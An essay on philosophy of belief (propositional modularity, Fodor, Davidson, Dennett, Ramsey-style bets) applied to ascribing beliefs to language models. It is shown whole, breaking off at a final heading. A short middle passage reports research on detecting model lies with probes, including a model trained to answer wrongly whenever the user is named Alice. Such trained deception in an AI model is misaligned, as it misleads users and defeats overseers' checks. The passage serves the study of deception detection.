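# Whether beliefs are discrete causal states, and what this means for ascribing beliefs to AI systems

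## Explaining actions by beliefs

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples such as the belief that one has a head and the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. People use beliefs above all to explain what others do. If a woman took an umbrella to work on a dry morning, it is usually enough to explain that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Hardly anyone objects to such explanations, but there is a dispute about what makes them true. The belief that it would rain may be a separate thing inside her that helped cause her to take the umbrella, or the explanation may describe her in some looser way. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because engineers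 and users have begun to explain what chatbots do in the same terms.

Expecting rain does not by itself explain why the woman took an umbrella. She must also believe that umbrellas keep water off, and she must mind getting wet; someone who enjoys a soaking can expect the same rain and leave the umbrella at home. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the general rule that a person who desires an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will take that action, all else being equal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw belief, desire and action as a triangle. Anyone who knows two of the three can make a reasonable guess at the third, but knowing only the action is much less help. The woman might have expected a dry day and taken the umbrella because she wanted to return it to its owner, who she believed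 would be at the office.

### Propositions and the states that carry them

What the woman believes is a proposition, something true or false that a sentence expresses. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Belief is one of several attitudes people take to propositions, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. She believes that it will rain, a farmer hopes that it will, and the host of a garden party fears that it will. The proposition is the same, but nobody would expect the three to act alike. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an account of a mind or a machine has to specify both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even once we know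 which proposition it represents, it matters a good deal whether the system believes it or has it as a goal.

The content of a belief is the proposition believed, which is distinct from the state that carries it. A colleague who heard the same forecast believes the same thing as the woman with the umbrella, but the state that holds the forecast in his brain is not the one that holds it in hers. A printed forecast and a broadcast one can also share a content, though ink carries one and sound the other. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the carrier a "vehicle", which in a neural network would be a pattern of activity. The word "belief" can mean either a proposition that many people accept or one person's state of accepting it, and only the state could have moved the woman's hand.

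Most of a person's beliefs are not in use at any given moment. Chalmers says he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is in use and dispositional, or standing, when it is not. The woman's belief about the rain was occurrent as she looked at the umbrella stand and dispositional ten minutes later, when she was on the phone about something else. It is natural to picture the mind fetching beliefs from a store and returning them after use.

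But storage cannot account for everything people believe. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, points out that we may credit someone with the belief that there are no kangaroos on Jupiter although it is "not represented at all in her mind". She would agree at once if asked, because it follows directly from things she does have in mind. Unlike the sleeper's belief about Paris, this tacit belief was never stored in her memory. People also have endlessly many tacit beliefs. Someone who knows that there are eight planets believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is hard to suppose that her brain stores each of these beliefs separately. A common proposal is that a tacit belief must follow quickly from something the person has stored. But quickness is a matter of degree, so the proposal draws no sharp line between what she tacitly believes and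 what she could merely work out.

Some tacit beliefs, unlike those in the examples about Jupiter, are relevant to what people do. The woman at the door presumably believed that her umbrella would not dissolve in water. She had never considered it, but she would have left the umbrella behind if she had believed it would dissolve.

### Three separate questions

A belief ascription is a statement that someone believes something, such as "She believes that it will rain." It raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the ascription predicts what she does, such as taking the umbrella, bringing in the washing, or looking surprised at a cloudless afternoon. The second is whether it corresponds to a distinct inner state, one that she could gain or lose while the rest of her mind stayed much the same. The third is whether that state has a definite content that she herself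 grasps.

Suppose that the ascription predicts her behaviour perfectly. She may have a stored representation of the coming rain. Or she may have lived by the sea for so long that low cloud, a change in the wind and the sight of neighbours in coats each set off a separate habit. Together these habits make her act exactly as someone who expects rain would, though no single state in her stands for rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, a chess program with a large number of specific strategies that result in it nearly always trying to bring its queen out early. An opponent can rely on this, but the program contains no instruction to bring the queen out early, nor anything from which such an instruction would quickly follow. Smith and colleagues consider a more extreme case, a machine that consists only of an enormous table of ready-made answers. An observer might classify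 some of the answers as deceptive, but no pattern in the table's internals need correspond to that description.

Predictive success is still some evidence of an inner state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that everyday psychology predicts people so well because beliefs and desires really exist as discrete structures in the brain. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, presents this argument but notes that, on a view like Fodor's, a system's behavior could make sense in terms of beliefs even if the system had no such states. The argument therefore depends on there being no better explanation of the predictive success. For the chess program, there is a better explanation, which its programmers can find by reading the code.

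An inner state can also be present when the prediction fails. The woman may have read the forecast at breakfast and still have it in memory, but leave without the umbrella because she is thinking about a meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps it to himself. Anyone who predicted his public conduct from that belief alone, ignoring his wish to stay alive, would get nearly all of it wrong.

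Even if the ascription predicts her action and a single inner state causes it, it may be unclear exactly what she believes. She might expect rain on her street or only somewhere in the city, before noon or later, and she might or might not count sleet. She takes the umbrella in every case. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who has forgotten his keycard and says that he left it at home. He might believe that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other, and there may be no deeper fact about which of these propositions he believes. A believer may also fail to understand the content fully. If the forecaster blamed "an occluded front", and she can say only that occluded fronts bring bad weather, then she accepts a sentence that she only half understands. Sperber built much of his theory on cases of this kind. Finally, a state can have clear, well-understood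 content without being a belief. She can imagine rain in full detail while writing a story, and still leave the umbrella at home.

The main theories of belief differ on which of these facts matter. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the causal role of a belief. Dispositionalists hold that it is to be disposed to act, think and feel as people who believe it typically do. Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well.

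The Stanford Encyclopedia judges that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist picture, but it also gives an example that counts against that picture. An alien named Rudolfo settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in ways that are perfectly normal by human standards. Many people want to say, without knowing anything about what is in his head, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist has to hold that he might still turn out not to believe it. A representationalist who also accepts propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaningful and causally active, would expect to find in Rudolfo a state for the field goal belief that he could lose without forgetting when taxes are due.

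### What a language model is, and why its beliefs matter

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and current chatbots and AI agents run on such models. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As Millière and Buckner describe it, training runs through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of a word) that actually comes next. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it responds to requests. After that, the weights stay the same from one use to the next. When a user types a question, the network uses the weights to compute activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on that particular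 text and lead to a probability for each possible next token. The network then adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. This division is a little too neat, because activations can also hold information throughout a long conversation. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes the knowledge in a model's weights from what its activations retain of text it has just read, which stays available for later questions without any change to the weights. A chatbot told that a user's umbrella is at the office may well use the fact forty messages later. If that is a belief, it behaves like a dispositional one, though it is not stored in the weights. Shevlin observes, however, that much of what a model picks up from a user is bound to a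 single context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once, whereas people can learn a fact in a moment and keep it for good.

Programmers already say that an assistant has gone wrong because it *thinks* they are using one tool when they are using another, and Smith and colleagues note that such remarks often help them correct it. What "thinks" refers to hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more when a model says something false. A model whose training text stops in June may be wrong about an event in July out of ignorance. To lie, on the definition that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model must state something it believes to be false. They mention a model that its developers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Such a model may "know" the right answer and state another, or its training may have led it to believe that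 the name changes which answer is right, and its output would be the same in either case.

Developers want to detect lies automatically, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers that read some property from a model's activations. To test a detector, they need examples already sorted into lies and honest mistakes, and sorting them requires a view about what the model believed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false. It acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, so it stipulates sufficient conditions for belief. One is that the model predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having internalised the statement as true. This is a sensible working rule, but it assumes that someone can tell what the model had to internalise.

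Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test how well an ascribed belief predicts a model's answers and decisions, but leave open whether believing consists only in such predictive success. Smith and colleagues accept that it does, at least for practical purposes. On their view, a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief predicts what the system does, and no inner representation is necessary. Someone who thinks a representation is necessary could accept all those predictions and still refuse to call a model's false statement a lie.

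## Inferring beliefs from what an agent does

Anyone who sees the woman take her umbrella has to guess both what she believes and what she wants from that one action. Frank Ramsey, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each proposed a systematic way to do this. Ramsey used bets, Davidson used speech, and Dennett used any behaviour we can predict by treating the agent as rational.

### Bets

We can infer little from the umbrella about how likely the woman thought rain was. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1, by the bets a person is willing to make. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 6 euros for sure and a ticket that pays 10 euros if it rains and nothing otherwise, and that every euro is worth the same to her, whatever the weather. If she believes to degree p that it will rain, the ticket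 is worth 10p euros to her. So 10p = 6, and her degree of belief is 0.6.

Ramsey wanted to work out from the same choices both what a person believes and how much she values different outcomes, which *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes as untangling belief from desire. He did not want to take the value of money for granted, because for most people the thousandth euro matters less than the first. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a bicycle to a coat, but does not mind whether she gets the bicycle on heads and the coat on tails or the other way round. Then she must believe in heads to degree 0.5, because if she thought heads more likely she would want the bicycle on heads. If she is also indifferent between this gamble and a radio, the radio's value to her is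 midway between those of the coat and the bicycle, so we can put the coat at 0, the radio at 0.5 and the bicycle at 1. These values can then be used to measure other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the radio and a bet that gives her the bicycle if it rains and the coat if it does not, her degree of belief in rain is 0.5.

This last step is a problem because a bicycle is worth less in the rain and a coat is worth more. One could describe the prizes more fully, as a bicycle-in-the-rain and a bicycle-in-the-dry, but then no prize is available in both kinds of weather, and the method gives no way to ask whether a prize's value changes with the weather. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) concludes that Ramsey's approach does not solve the problem with either description.

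In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved a general representation theorem. Such theorems start from conditions on an agent's preferences, for instance that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If her preferences meet all the conditions, there are probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much each outcome is worth) such that she always prefers the option with the higher score. An option's score is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theorem proves that she chooses as someone with those probabilities and utilities would, but it doesn't prove that she has them. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes on Moriarty's beliefs and values but somehow keeps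 his own preferences, in which case the theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before.

In the rain bet, the same choice can fit quite different beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks rain exactly as likely as not, and runs a café with all its tables outdoors. She earns little on wet days, so an extra euro is worth 1.5 times as much to her when it rains. Counting a dry-weather euro as one unit, 6 euros for sure are worth 0.5 × 6 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5 units to her. The ticket, which pays 10 euros if it rains, is worth 0.5 × 10 × 1.5 = 7.5 units. She is therefore indifferent, just like an agent who believes in rain to degree 0.6 and values money the same in all weathers. If wet-weather money were worth three times as much to her, the same choice would fit a belief of one third. Larger stakes would not distinguish these cases, since 60 euros for sure against 100 if it rains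 leads to the same equation. Her bets depend on the probability of rain multiplied by the value of money in the rain, so neither can be worked out from the bets alone.

Paying the café owner for an accurate forecast does not reveal her degree of belief either. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes one such payment scheme, the Brier score. She announces a probability of rain, x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² euros if it rains and 1 − x² euros if it does not. Someone who values money equally whether or not it rains does best on average by announcing her real degree of belief. The café owner believes in rain to degree 0.5 but does best by announcing 0.6, because she values money more when it rains.

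In Baccelli's version of the story, Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either kill her or cure her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. His bets meet all of Savage's conditions and fit a probability of two thirds that she will live. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would bet as if he were certain that she would survive.

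Some theorists reply that this is no problem, because both sets of numbers predict the agent's bets equally well. That is true, but *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) points out that people often want to know a belief for other reasons. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, without caring what the expert buys. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

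Tsakas offers a better method. In his example, a wife privately gives her paralysed husband a 10 per cent chance of recovery, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered. The experimenter tells her that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but has no reason to care which of the two he took once that is settled. Her bets on the placebo, one conditional on his recovery and one on his not recovering, should therefore reveal her beliefs about it. If she thinks the drug would raise his chances to 30 per cent, she will put the probability that he took the placebo at 25 per cent if he recovers and about 56 per cent if he does not. These average out to the even chance she started from only if her prior for his recovery is 20 per cent, which implies that she gives him 10 per cent on the placebo. The method is ingenious, but it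 still assumes that she does not mind how he recovers. Tsakas acknowledges that no choice she makes could test this assumption, but argues that an experimenter can pick a side bet for which it is easy to believe.

Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting numbers describe anything in the agent's head. Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that on standard readings the probabilities and utilities are not fundamentally real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* lean toward treating them as real, because real beliefs and desires would best explain why the preferences fit. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of the numbers with one on which they express a condition of consistency. Even if the numbers do describe something real, a good fit supports probabilities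 and utilities only in combination, and the café owner's bets fit many combinations.

This method is even harder to apply to language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, one can offer a model a bet but cannot pay the model, and it might not care about money anyway. They therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the network. Their remark that models do no long-term planning is now out of date, because models carry out long tasks as agents, and researchers have begun to infer beliefs from these models' choices. But the researchers have to assume something about what the model is trying to achieve, just as anyone using Ramsey's method has to assume that a bicycle is worth the same whether or not it rains.

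### Speech

Asking people what they believe only moves the difficulty to interpreting their answers, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson saw. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he considers an interpreter who has no dictionary and doesn't know the speaker's language. She can observe that a man called Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" at certain times. But he accepts it partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and she starts out knowing neither.

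Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about what is in front of him and that his beliefs mostly hang together. If Kurt and his neighbours accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and reject it when it is dry, she can take it to mean that it is raining. Once she has interpreted many sentences in this way, she can begin to say where Kurt is mistaken. Davidson did not regard the assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity, as a courtesy. If an interpreter finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything, the likelier explanation is that she has misunderstood him. (Ethnographers who report that a whole people believes something absurd run into this difficulty, and Sperber took it up.)

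Even with the principle of charity, an interpreter can often explain the same remark in more than one way. In another of Davidson's examples, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and he admires the "handsome yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To decide, you have to draw on other things he says and does, which also need interpreting. An interpreter using this method ascribes beliefs as parts of a whole, and the method doesn't require each belief to have a matching part in the brain.

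### The intentional stance

Dennett, also an American philosopher, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set without knowing how it works. One can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Dennett is an interpretationist, so for him being a believer is just being reliably predictable in this way. He accepted that the strategy is not always worth using. One could say that a lectern believes it is where it is and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we did not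 already know.

Dennett describes a programmer who says that a rival's chess program *thinks* it should get its queen out early. The program does keep bringing its queen out early, though no line of its code contains that instruction. If its designer wanted to stop this, he would have to change several rules, perhaps one that rewards mobility and another that rewards early threats. Each change would also alter how the program plays its other pieces, so he could not remove the "belief" alone.

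Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a belief inferred from behaviour can be a real pattern rather than a convenient fiction. He used pictures made of black and white dots, such as a row of regular black bars in which a few dots have the wrong colour. Someone could record the picture by listing every dot, or more briefly by writing "regular black bars, with these exceptions". For Dennett, the pattern is real because it allows this shorter description. Someone else might prefer an even shorter description that gets more dots wrong, and he thought there might be no further fact about which of them has found the true pattern. Similarly, he thought that if two sets of beliefs and desires predicted everything an agent did equally well, it could be indeterminate which set she had. The rain bet is a weaker case for indeterminacy, because it concerns only bets. If an insurer covered the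 café owner's losses on wet days, her bets should move towards 0.5, while those of an agent who really believed in rain to degree 0.6 would not change.

On this view, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how regular its behaviour is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find that its behaviour in games suggests such goals but does not establish them.

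### From predicting an action to causing it

Suppose now that the woman expects rain and wants to stay dry, and also wants to return the umbrella to the colleague who owns it. Either is a good reason for taking it, and an observer who ascribes both will correctly predict that she takes it. But perhaps she took it only to return it. Davidson (1963), in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, built his best-known argument on the possibility that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason why she did it. Showing how the action fits her beliefs and desires does not identify the reason she acted on, because her expectation of rain fits the action whether or not it moved her. Davidson's answer is that the belief and desire that explain an action are its cause. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that his main support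 for this is the lack of any real alternative.

The argument requires some causal difference between taking the umbrella for the rain and taking it for the colleague, but the two beliefs need not be separate things in the woman's head, only one of which caused her to act. Davidson's own comparisons suggest that the difference may involve very little. He says that a bridge collapses because of a structural defect and a plane crashes on takeoff because the air is too warm. But a defect may lie in how the whole bridge carries its load, and warm air is not a component of the plane. He adds that the immediate cause of an action is often the *onset* of a state, as when a driver notices his turning and signals. In the woman's case, it might be the sight of a cloud or the thought of her colleague. Each could act on the same memories and habits, with none reserved for either belief, and she would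 still have taken the umbrella because of one belief and not the other.

Tacit beliefs show more clearly that we can explain an action by a belief without assuming that the belief is a separate state in the brain. The woman took the umbrella partly because she believed it would not dissolve, but few people would suppose that her brain held a separate state for that belief.

Separate states seem more necessary if she had both reasons in mind and either would have been enough. Asking what she would have done without the first can't tell us which one moved her, because she would have taken the umbrella anyway. If there is still a fact about which reason moved her, the two must have been distinguishable in the process that led to the action. Philosophers have developed this argument with examples about a woman called Alice and about Inspector Clouseau, in which one belief leads to an action and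 another belief that could have done so plays no part. But one can deny that there is always such a fact. Even if there is, it concerns what happened as she reached for the umbrella, and two thoughts may be distinct at that moment even if her memory never stored them separately.

Davidson does not seem to have thought his argument required a separate state for each belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he denied that any strict laws connect mental states with physical ones. That would be an odd position for someone who expected to find each belief as a distinct item in the brain.

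Not everyone accepts Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. Glock contrasts it with the view that a reason is what the agent believes, such as that it will rain, rather than her state of believing it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that several opponents have met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. Capraru still thinks that reasons are causes, because people often do what they have reason to do, and this would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons played no part in producing their actions. This argument seems stronger than Davidson's, but both are compatible with a person's outlook as a whole causing their actions.

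Davidson also came to see that the right kind of belief and desire can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Speaks notes that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and that it is difficult to say what this way is. The same difficulty arises when someone finds a state in a brain or a neural network that seems to mean the right thing and affects what the system does.

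### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block objects to judging minds by behaviour on grounds that do not depend on Davidson's view of reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who give a machine a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party's answers consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the reply. It repeats this after each new sentence from the person, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Anyone who ascribed Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it would predict its answers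 very well, even though it only matches strings of letters.

Block holds that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, however clever its programmers were. This is his reply to the objection that every computer gets its intelligence from its programmers. But when his machine makes a pun, it repeats one that a programmer thought of for that exact conversation. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block rules out only this one way of producing answers and allows any other, including whatever Martians might use. This answers the further objection that he requires intelligent beings to think as humans do.

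The machine's size is a more serious problem. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. A conversation of a hundred sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly. If that claim were true, anything conceivable that had the capacity would be intelligent.

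Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation if it had to obey the laws of physics. He assumes that the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every smallest volume that physicists use, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. At ordinary speaking speed it runs out of storage after about 37 seconds, or 27 once he allows for the time signals take to cross the universe. A universe ten times as old would add little more than half a second, because on his figures each further second of talk multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Shieber (2006) had already proposed that a conversational test should count as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, and he thinks this weakening makes no practical difference.

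Block and Shieber can both be right. Block shows that sensible talk is not the same thing as intelligence, and Shieber shows that nobody will ever encounter a lookup table that can talk sensibly for an hour. A chatbot that does so in an unscripted conversation must be working out at least some of its answers. Block's comparison with a toaster therefore doesn't apply to it, but the chatbot might still work out its answers the way the chess program chooses its moves, with no separate state for each thing it appears to believe.

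## The view that each belief is a separate inner cause

The chess program contains no separate state for its apparent belief about the queen, but people usually talk about one another as if each belief were a state of its own. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) call this assumption "propositional modularity". They define it as the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" that help to produce further attitudes and, in the end, behaviour. They argue that everyday psychology assumes such states, not that people have them. They think that if human memory turned out to work like certain neural networks, we should conclude that there are no beliefs, as chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston.

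### Henry, Alice and Inspector Clouseau

A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain it, lose it, use it or leave it idle independently of her other states. The state need not be stored in one place. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence without changing the rest of the text.

Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. They think our immediate understanding of this story shows that we think of beliefs as things people can lose one at a time. They accept that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without many other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also accept that when Henry first learned where the keys were, he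 may have concluded that they were not in his jacket, though he may not have. He could even go on searching the bedroom without using the belief about the refrigerator that was still in his memory.

Calling the states semantically interpretable means that each has a meaning, and that we can generalise about people by what their beliefs mean. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. We expect this of anyone with those two beliefs, however different they are in other ways. Philosophers call a description "projectable" if it supports generalisations of this kind. "Believes that the train will be late" is projectable, but we can predict almost nothing about what a person will do or think next from the description "was born on a Tuesday".

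Alice wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be there. She went to the office. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that only her wish to talk to her assistant caused her to go, although her wish to send e-mail would have been enough to take her there if he had been away.

A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues say that we expect there to be a fact about which of these he did, even if he has known about the hotel for months.

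It is plausible that we expect an answer if Clouseau remembers thinking of the train, but less obvious if he simply heard the story and felt sure it was false. Most people would probably say that he knew the butler could not have been telling the truth, and see no need to ask which belief led him to that conclusion.

### What common sense is committed to

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, doubts that anyone can lose exactly one belief. In her version of the story, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. He must then also have lost the beliefs that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We count these as different beliefs, so he has lost several.

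Apart from this, Egan accepts that everyday psychology treats beliefs as meaningful inner states that cause what people do. She denies that everyday psychology includes any view about how the brain or mind produces these states. Children can ascribe beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven, and she finds no evidence that they have any opinion about what produces them. Adults largely agree about who believes what, but they disagree about what a belief is made of, or have no idea. Whether a neighbour's beliefs are discrete computational states, large structures in his brain or "mysterious soulstuff" makes no difference to predicting what he will do.

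Egan also argues that something can be a distinct cause in one science without being a distinct unit in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which she thinks biochemists may never recognise as a unit. This is a poor example, because a change to a single letter of the DNA causes the disease. A bank transfer illustrates her point better, since it is a single event with definite effects even if the bank's computers carry it out in thousands of steps shared with other transfers.

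This does not make her a behaviourist. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice remotely. We could predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to it, but the beliefs would not be its own, because nothing inside it plays the right causal role in producing that behaviour. She thinks common sense rules out this robot as a believer but rules out very little else.

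Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents defenders of propositional modularity with a dilemma. They may mean only that something in the head makes it true that Henry has forgotten about the keys. Common sense probably assumes this, but any brain or network that produced the right behaviour could meet that condition. Or they may mean that the head contains separate items with the right meanings and effects. This is a real claim about how minds work, but Bogdan sees no evidence that common sense makes it.

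He finds no such evidence in the way people ascribe beliefs. I can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult who speaks another language, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that their heads contain anything similar. I can also say that a woman saw the boat or saw that it was approaching, but nobody concludes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts. Introspection doesn't provide the evidence either. When Bogdan lets his mind wander, he finds barely formed ideas that interrupt one another. His thoughts have a clear structure when he puts them into words, but that structure may come from the words.

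Bogdan and Egan argue persuasively that the grammar of "David believes that the sand is hot" is a poor guide to the structure of what is in David's head. Bogdan is less persuasive about causes. He suggests that belief ascriptions may serve to summarise what someone says and does, but a summary of Alice's behaviour would mention her trip to the office and leave out why she went. We seem to assume that acting for one reason differs from acting for another. Whether that difference lies in separate stored items is a question for psychology, and Jerry Fodor's is the best-developed theory that it does.

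### Sentences in the head

According to Fodor, to think that Marvin is melancholy, a person must stand in some relation to an inner representation of Marvin as melancholy, and not, for instance, as moody. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that such representations belong to a mental language, which philosophers call Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* puts his account of belief as the claim that a person believes that P if and only if she stands in the belief relation to a mental representation that means that P.

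A representation counts as a belief because of what it does, such as serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. Following Stephen Schiffer (1981), philosophers often say that such a representation is in the person's "belief box". The woman with the umbrella would have the Mentalese sentence for "it will rain" in her belief box, while the farmer who hopes for rain would have a sentence with the same meaning in his desire box. The box is a metaphor for a role and does not imply that the brain stores all beliefs in one place.

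Fodor's main evidence for the inner words was that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three inner words in a different order. If each thought were an unstructured whole, it would be a coincidence that people who can think one can nearly always think the other.

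Clouseau's reasoning shows how such a mind would draw an inference. His belief box already contains three inner sentences: "the hotel is closed", "if the hotel is closed, the butler did not spend the evening there", and "if the butler claims he spent the evening at the hotel but did not, he is lying". Hearing the butler's story adds a fourth, "the butler claims he spent the evening at the hotel".

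The system now copies H from long-term memory into a small working memory. It searches for a conditional whose "if" part has the same form as H, and finds "if H, then not E". A built-in rule makes it write the "then" part, "not E", in the belief box. The system joins this to "the butler claims E", finds that the pair matches the "if" part of the other conditional, and writes "the butler is lying". If Clouseau's desire box contains a sentence about exposing liars, he may now accuse the butler.

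The sentence about the train stays in long-term memory throughout. Anyone with a record of what the system copied could tell that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel. If someone then deleted H, the sentence about the hotel, he could no longer reach his conclusion from that belief, but he could still reach it from his belief about the train. So a mind like this meets every requirement of propositional modularity, and there is a definite answer about which belief Clouseau used, even if he felt only that the story was false.

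The system never needs to understand what H means. It compares shapes, as a computer does, and it reaches true conclusions from true premises because its rules suit the meanings of "if", "and" and "not". Fodor thought this explained how a physical thing could be rational. Critics reply that if only the shapes have effects, what a belief means makes no difference to what it causes. This is awkward for a defender of propositional modularity, since Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense treats a belief as having its effects because of what it means.

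The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers widely regard Fodor's answer to this objection as problematic. Some defenders of Mentalese instead maintain that computation can be sensitive to meaning. A baseball's momentum can break a window even though the window does not represent the momentum. In the same way, the meaning of an inner "and" might affect what a system does with it even though nothing in the system interprets that meaning.

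Tacit beliefs are also a problem for this view, because nobody has an inner sentence for each of them. Fodor restricted his theory to beliefs that are causes in a mental process, and summed it up in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The slogan doesn't apply to rules, because a system can follow a rule without storing a sentence that states it, as Clouseau's system does with a rule for conditionals. Dennett's chess program represents the positions on the board but never consults a rule to get its queen out early, so Fodor can deny that it believes it should, in the sense of belief his theory covers.

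If the woman has no inner sentence for the belief that her umbrella will not dissolve, this reply requires Fodor to deny that the belief helped to cause her action, although we would ordinarily say it did. He has to attribute her behaviour to other beliefs and to the way her mind uses them. He was willing to depart from everyday talk because he wanted states that resemble beliefs closely enough to support a science.

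### Adding and removing one proposition

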